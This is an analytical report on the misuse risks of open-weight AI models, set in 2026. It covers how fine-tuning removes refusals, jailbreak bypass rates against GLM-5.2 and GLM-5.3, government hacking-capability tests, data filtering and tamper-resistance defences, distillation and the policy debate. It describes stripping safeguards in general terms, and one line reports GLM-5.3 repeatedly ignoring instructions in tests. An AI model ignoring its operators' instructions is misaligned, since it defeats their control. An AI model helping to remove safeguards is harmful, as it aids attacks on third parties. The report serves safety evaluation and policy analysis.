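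External safeguards such as classifiers can still be useful even when users can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other developers can build them into products. A third-party host can also run classifiers, keep logs and ban customers, so someone who rents an open-weight model from a careful host may face much the same obstacles as a user of a proprietary model. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware faces only the safeguards trained into the weights.

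### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. This second stage changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it. Someone who has the weights can train the model further toward different behavior, which can remove the refusals without removing the knowledge.

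Attackers also have an easier task than with a hosted model, because they can try as often as they like and keep whichever version works, and no provider will notice the attempts or fix the weakness. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning made models more likely to produce harmful answers. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make undoing them more laborious.

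### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's safeguards before anyone had tampered with them. It first sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking. Many security tasks can serve either attack or defence, so each request had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 published jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one for that model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

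GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when nobody stated a harmful purpose. It never refused during the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. In each task, a model receives a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and counted how many the model completed before a refusal or a classifier stopped the work.

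GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded willingness and detail but not accuracy, so some of the answers may have been wrong. It tested the American models with their classifiers on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own server. The difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models therefore reflects the missing classifiers as well as any difference in training.

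Tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, seem to contradict part of this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The wording of the tasks may explain the disagreement, since GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's hacking requests when they included a malicious purpose but never refused the exploit tasks. Competent criminals have no reason to reveal their purpose. In the cases Anthropic described, Claude's refusals were also most reliable against openly malicious requests.

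CAISI calls its findings a lower bound because it measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts. It did not test versions modified to remove the refusals.

Models without safeguards are easy to find. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) describes a search of Hugging Face that found about 7,000 models explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. This count doesn't measure how many dangerous users there are. Many of the models may be small or near-copies, and people also want unrestricted models for fiction or security research. The count also leaves out versions that people keep to themselves or publish without a label.

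### Testing the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what an attacker could do with the model. They removed its refusals and fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model performed worse than o3, a proprietary model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

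OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so a test like this comes closer to an upper bound on the danger. It is still an estimate, because people may later find better training methods or connect the model to new tools. The test also compares the model with others available in mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a stronger model. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, which could have biased its judgment.

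When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. They also read the technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned choosing training data or examples with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have taken precautions that they did not write about, but outsiders cannot assess those.

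### Leaving knowledge out

If a model never learns dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it that material as well as remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained some models on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of terms, then used a classifier to judge many of them more closely. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

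The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples. The UK AI Security Institute says filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after pretraining, without a significant loss of performance. The institute and Casper both took part in the study, so these are the developers' own results. Anthropic has also found that filtering can reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

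Ten thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, but nobody knows how much that would slow down a serious attacker.

Filtering can also fail without any fine-tuning. A filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so a model might look up what its developer left out. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without background knowledge would search less well, as a person would, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

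The method seems to work when developers remove an entire area of science, but less well for niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about software vulnerabilities could not help a programmer fix them.

Results also depend on how a developer filters the data. Wallace and colleagues found the filtering applied to gpt-oss ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or what the filtering cost, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. A larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless ones.

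### Training models to resist tampering

A developer can also try to protect a model after pretraining. It can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. It can also delete the weights that seem to matter most for a dangerous subject, or disrupt the internal activity associated with that subject. Many of these methods are forms of unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge that a model already has.

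Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly so far. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

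Independent attackers probably do better because they can try attacks the defence's designers did not expect. Casper and colleagues note that researchers usually train a model against a narrow class of attacks, and that a defence that stops one kind of tampering can fail against another.

Some researchers have tried planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures in a model, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. The false beliefs often fail to carry over to differently worded questions, and changing one belief can unintentionally change others.

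Combining defences might help, since they fail in different ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But those methods did not survive tampering, so an attacker could remove the protection first and then supply the information.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which fall into five groups:

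| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; how dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
| Training | How to make unlearning survive tampering; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information that it looks up |
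| Testing | How to build reliable common tests; which modifications represent the worst case; how to find the most effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that a developer withholds; how to make such partial releases cheaper; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to work out which models derive from which; how to prove at reasonable cost how a developer trained a model |

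In a partial release, users run some of the model on their own computers while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer can still monitor use, but sending data back and forth for every answer is slow. Attackers can also rebuild the missing part easily if it is small. Encryption could let people hold a copy that runs only with the developer's help, but existing systems handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.2 has.

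Companies have limited reason to pay for this research. A developer that filters its data or protects its weights bears the cost, while the benefit goes mostly to people who might otherwise have become victims. Casper and colleagues also see a risk that researchers may spend years on a defence that only partly works.

### Delaying the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but it announced on August 14, 2026, that it would hold back the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It said the new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the delay was needed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

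Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the partners had a head start of 11 days. A head start helps defenders only if they can find flaws, write fixes and get users to install the fixes before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its own model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations for much longer. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for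 more.

Data filtering was hardly an option for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. It said an open world "must also have an open shield" and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not only the organisations that closed-model companies choose.

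The licence does little to limit misuse. noze describes it as close to the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use, but with one exception for cases above 10 billion dollars. Even a strict licence would mainly affect companies that a developer can identify and sue, since criminals who ignore laws against hacking are unlikely to obey a licence.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that taking a model off download sites slows its spread. A safer replacement may also draw honest users away from it, but neither measure stops people who want the dangerous abilities from keeping their copies.

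Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can also struggle to identify which models break their rules and should be removed. Current methods would need millions of comparisons to trace how all the models on such a site descend from one another, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Keeping the weights private is a surer option for a developer that expects serious harm.

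### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On September 29, about five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

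*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises measurements of GLM-5.3's abilities. On ExploitBench, the model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly five months earlier, did so in 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. On a second test, which required taking complete control of programs from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

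One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. Simple techniques succeed so often that many attackers would not need to spend this money.

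Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to proprietary models and has accused Z.ai of trying to copy Claude's abilities. It therefore had reasons to make the release look reckless. Its finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable has support from others, however:

- CAISI published its own assessment on September 17, which Fasano and colleagues quote as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
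- Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

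The bypass rates come from Anthropic itself. CAISI's and SaferAI's results make it plausible that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but those results are for the earlier GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it strengthened the protections for GLM-5.3. Claude's success against simple techniques does not show that it would withstand expert attackers. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other proprietary models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

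Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such hacking skills would make cyber threats grow faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) responds that tests of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, suggested a smaller danger when GLM-5.3 first appeared. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. But later results for GLM-5.3 show that at least one open-weight model had become much better at such tasks. GLM-5.3's near-tie with a five-month-old proprietary model also fits the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute measured for GLM-5.2.

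Anthropic's report renewed a wider argument about open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. Her argument is a reason to accept some misuse and does not dispute Anthropic's measurements. Z.ai's defence of the release in August was also about who should have such tools.

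### Misuse that investigators have found

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. Casper quotes a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, that offenders continue to choose open models to produce such images. The models run offline on the offender's own device, where there is little opportunity to moderate or detect the material. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this crime.

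Investigators can learn which tools offenders prefer without identifying the model behind each picture, which would be much harder. A developer can build a watermark into a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or quantization. If police can get the offender's computer, it may hold better evidence.

Developers of image and video models have also reported few precautions. Casper and colleagues looked at five families of models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Only the reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mentioned selecting training data for safety, each in three sentences or fewer. Better practice would come too late for the older models, because people already have the files.

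People have also fine-tuned open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues. This shows that such models exist, but not how many attacks they contributed to or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

Extremist use is harder to connect to open weights. Researchers have recorded plots and attacks in which people used AI, but their records may not show whether the model was hosted or downloaded. Court records and seized devices can settle this in individual cases, often long after the event. A group that used only a downloaded model and was never caught would not appear in any of these records.

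In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is a program that gives a model tasks and tools and carries out the model's instructions. Investigators may be able to recognise the agent from traces it leaves on a victim's systems, but an open-source agent can use either a hosted or a downloaded model. To blame public weights for the attack, investigators would also need evidence of which model was used, such as the model's files or the attackers' records of where they sent requests.

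## Does closed access keep dangerous capabilities out of reach?

A safeguard on a hosted model prevents harm only if the people it stops can't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and its provider blocks 90% of them. If 80% of those 90 people can find equally good help from another source, the provider stops 18. If only 10% can, it stops 81. In general, the number stopped is:

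*N* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

Here *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *b* is the share the provider blocks, and *s* is the share of blocked people who find equal help elsewhere. When *s* is 80%, better safeguards make little difference. Raising *b* from 90% to 99% stops only about two more of every 100 would-be misusers.

The same numbers give the marginal risk of publishing the weights, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. If the safeguards in a downloaded copy stop nobody, publication helps 18 more people in the first case and 81 more in the second.

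The value of *s* depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the software flaws that led to the suspension of Fable 5, so *s* was probably high for that task. It was much lower for the most advanced exploits. The value also depends on the person, since a criminal group that can rent servers has more alternatives than someone with only a laptop.

### A framework for marginal risk

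Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would misuse a model and how, then establishes how much of this misuse would happen without open-weight models and how well existing defences cope with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of the risk that open-weight models add, asks how easily people could defend against this added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

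Kapoor and colleagues found that the existing research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. For instance, a study might show that a model gives information about a pathogen, but not whether a search engine gives the same information. In their own analysis, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the conclusion about software flaws is out of date.

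The baseline for marginal risk also rises with every release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 5% to the existing risk, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by comparing it in this way with the open-weight models already available in 2025.

### The AI Security Institute's gap study

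An attacker who can't get help from a proprietary model can often try an open-weight one, so *s* depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of this lag for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier proprietary models.

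The institute first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Of these, 18 suited a technically trained person who knows little about security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

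The institute also tested whether the models could attack a simulated company network on their own. The network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models.

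From these results, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

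The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it used only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long task going. The researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they probably slightly underestimated what those models can do.

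The study covers only hacking and does not predict future gaps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. As of July, nobody knew how soon an open-weight model would match them.

### Why another institute found a larger gap

In May 2026, CAISI, the US testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends on the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

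*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 therefore has odds of about three to one, or a 75% chance. The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

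The two institutes measured different things. CAISI's figure gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking makes up only a fifth of it. CAISI also uses some tests whose tasks are not public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on those. It scored 44% on PortBench, the private programming test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek scored 90% and Opus 91%.

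On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model appeared only about two months behind. Developers can choose tests on which their models do well, and public test questions can end up in training data. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

CAISI and AISI agree more closely when they measure the same thing. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, but matched Opus 4.6, four months older, in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 had also performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks.

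### Later results

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released proprietary models had completed it before, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten.

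The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3 on long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Proprietary models began solving some of them in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could solve some too, but that the best proprietary models were still more reliable on the hardest tests.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on a combined measure of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

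In December, an open-weight model performed about as well in hacking tests as a model that Anthropic had never offered to the public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the tests, which used three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference means little. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do. Neither could take over the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

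Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost as much, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the small network. These networks again had no active defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company.

The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public proprietary models by 64 days when its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, trailed by 175 days.

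| Open-weight model | Source of the estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five areas, including hacking | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
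| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General ability | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Simulated networks | About 5 months |

The lags are measured from a proprietary model's release, although the company may have had the model for some time before that. They also compare the models' capabilities without accounting for safeguards that limit what an attacker can get a model to do. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the American models had their external safeguards switched off. A criminal using the hosted versions would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The open-weight model could therefore be more useful to someone planning an attack, even while it is months behind.

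### Distillation

Open-weight developers can catch up with stronger models partly through distillation, which means training on those models' answers. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that distillation is fairly common in the AI industry. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, because a stronger model supplies worked examples. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He said it could bring them within a few months of American models but not past them.

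On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

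Outsiders have little evidence to settle this. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) says this may not be true, and Z.ai did not comment. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's test results support the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's technology. Kimi K3 did well in general but poorly at building exploits. This would fit distillation, because a model can't copy answers that the stronger model's safeguards withhold, but a developer that spent less effort on security training could get the same results.

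GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can also build dangerous abilities itself. The model's practice at finding vulnerabilities would have worked without any answers from Claude, though Z.ai may have used distillation at other stages. Blocking distillation could therefore slow open-weight developers and keep *s* lower for longer, but it would not stop them.

### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would remove the lag, because the thief would have the model itself. The weights can also leak from people with permission to use them. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

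*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's systems, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. It defines five levels of security. Nevo and colleagues concluded that reaching the highest, which should withstand the most capable states, would take years of further work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft.

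Someone who steals a model's weights might not publish them. A government that stole a model for its own military would have good reason to keep it secret, and ordinary criminals would then gain nothing from the theft. Distillation has so far been a larger concern than theft in the spread of capabilities to the public, because many of the companies accused of it publish their models' weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

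The debate over open-weight models intensified sharply after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16. Its performance was close to that of the best American models, and reports soon followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open weights, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the initial signatories. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position on open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's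 lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. They also say that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Smaller companies also object to a ban. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, called it "an existential threat" to hundreds of businesses, as quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

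Amodei replied on July 27 in a post published by Anthropic. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main worry was that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models could be riskier here because developers can't monitor them or take them back. But he pointed out that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce this risk, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

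Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and signs that a model might not behave as intended. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

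Every company in the dispute had money at stake. Free models compete with the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. Critics such as David Sacks say that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies. Amodei's proposals would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, even without a ban. Nvidia loses sales because of limits on exports to China. OpenAI signed the letter, though it still earned most of its money from proprietary models.

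The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but it expected that restrictions would favour large AI companies and fail to stop sophisticated attackers.

### Two arguments against gating the frontier

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that restricting the best models can leave defenders worse off. Saxe wrote it in June 2026, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, attackers who used a leading model risked having their methods and targets exposed by the provider's logs. GLM-5.2 removed this risk because a group could run it privately on eight data-centre processors. Meanwhile, defenders had lost access to Mythos, which ran on servers that its provider monitored for abuse. Saxe wants security teams and the companies that supply them to have the best models, even if attackers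 sometimes get access too.

Some of his evidence was too favourable to GLM-5.2. He cited users who found it as good, or nearly as good, as Opus 4.8, but both institutes later found that its hacking ability matched that of older Claude models. Attackers also kept using Claude through the summer despite the logs, often with stolen keys. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since strengthened his argument, because attackers can now download a model that equals Mythos 5 in some tests, while most defenders never had access to Mythos 5. However, his argument is a better case for widening defenders' access than for publishing weights, and a provider can widen access by vetting more organisations.

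Elizabeth Seger's argument about concentration of power would hold even if closed access stopped every attack. If a few companies hold all the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government that controls those companies also controls the models. Seger has not treated this as decisive in every case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which she co-wrote, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish and suggested other ways to share their benefits and the decisions about them.

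### Can defenders use the delay?

If open-weight models always catch up within months, closed access only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Its supporters argue that the delay is valuable because defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The main example is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that the selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 was released.

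How much this helps depends on how quickly users install the fixes. If they patch 20% of the remaining flaws each month, about a third are still open after a five-month delay. If they patch only 2% a month, as might happen with equipment that is hard to take offline, about 90% are still open.

Security fixes can also help attackers. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive the update that contains it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that this was a controlled test and that more than 200 million people use Firefox. Attackers with such a model could use a fix to target users who haven't yet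 installed it. Delaying attackers' access to such models would be more useful if software makers used the delay to get fixes to users faster as well as to find flaws.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models favour defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits a browser that updates itself on millions of computers better than it fits old hospital equipment, where Papadatos's objection applies. A few months' delay is therefore most useful to organisations that already update quickly.

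The delay is harder to use because no one knows when it will end. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best proprietary models in 2027. Defenders can plan around such a forecast, but each new release makes some of their earlier preparations insufficient.

### Why biology is different

Defending people against a new virus takes much longer than patching software. Amodei warns in a post that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Governments would have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. They could use a delay of several months to improve disease monitoring or the screening of DNA orders, but could hardly finish preparing for a pandemic in that time.

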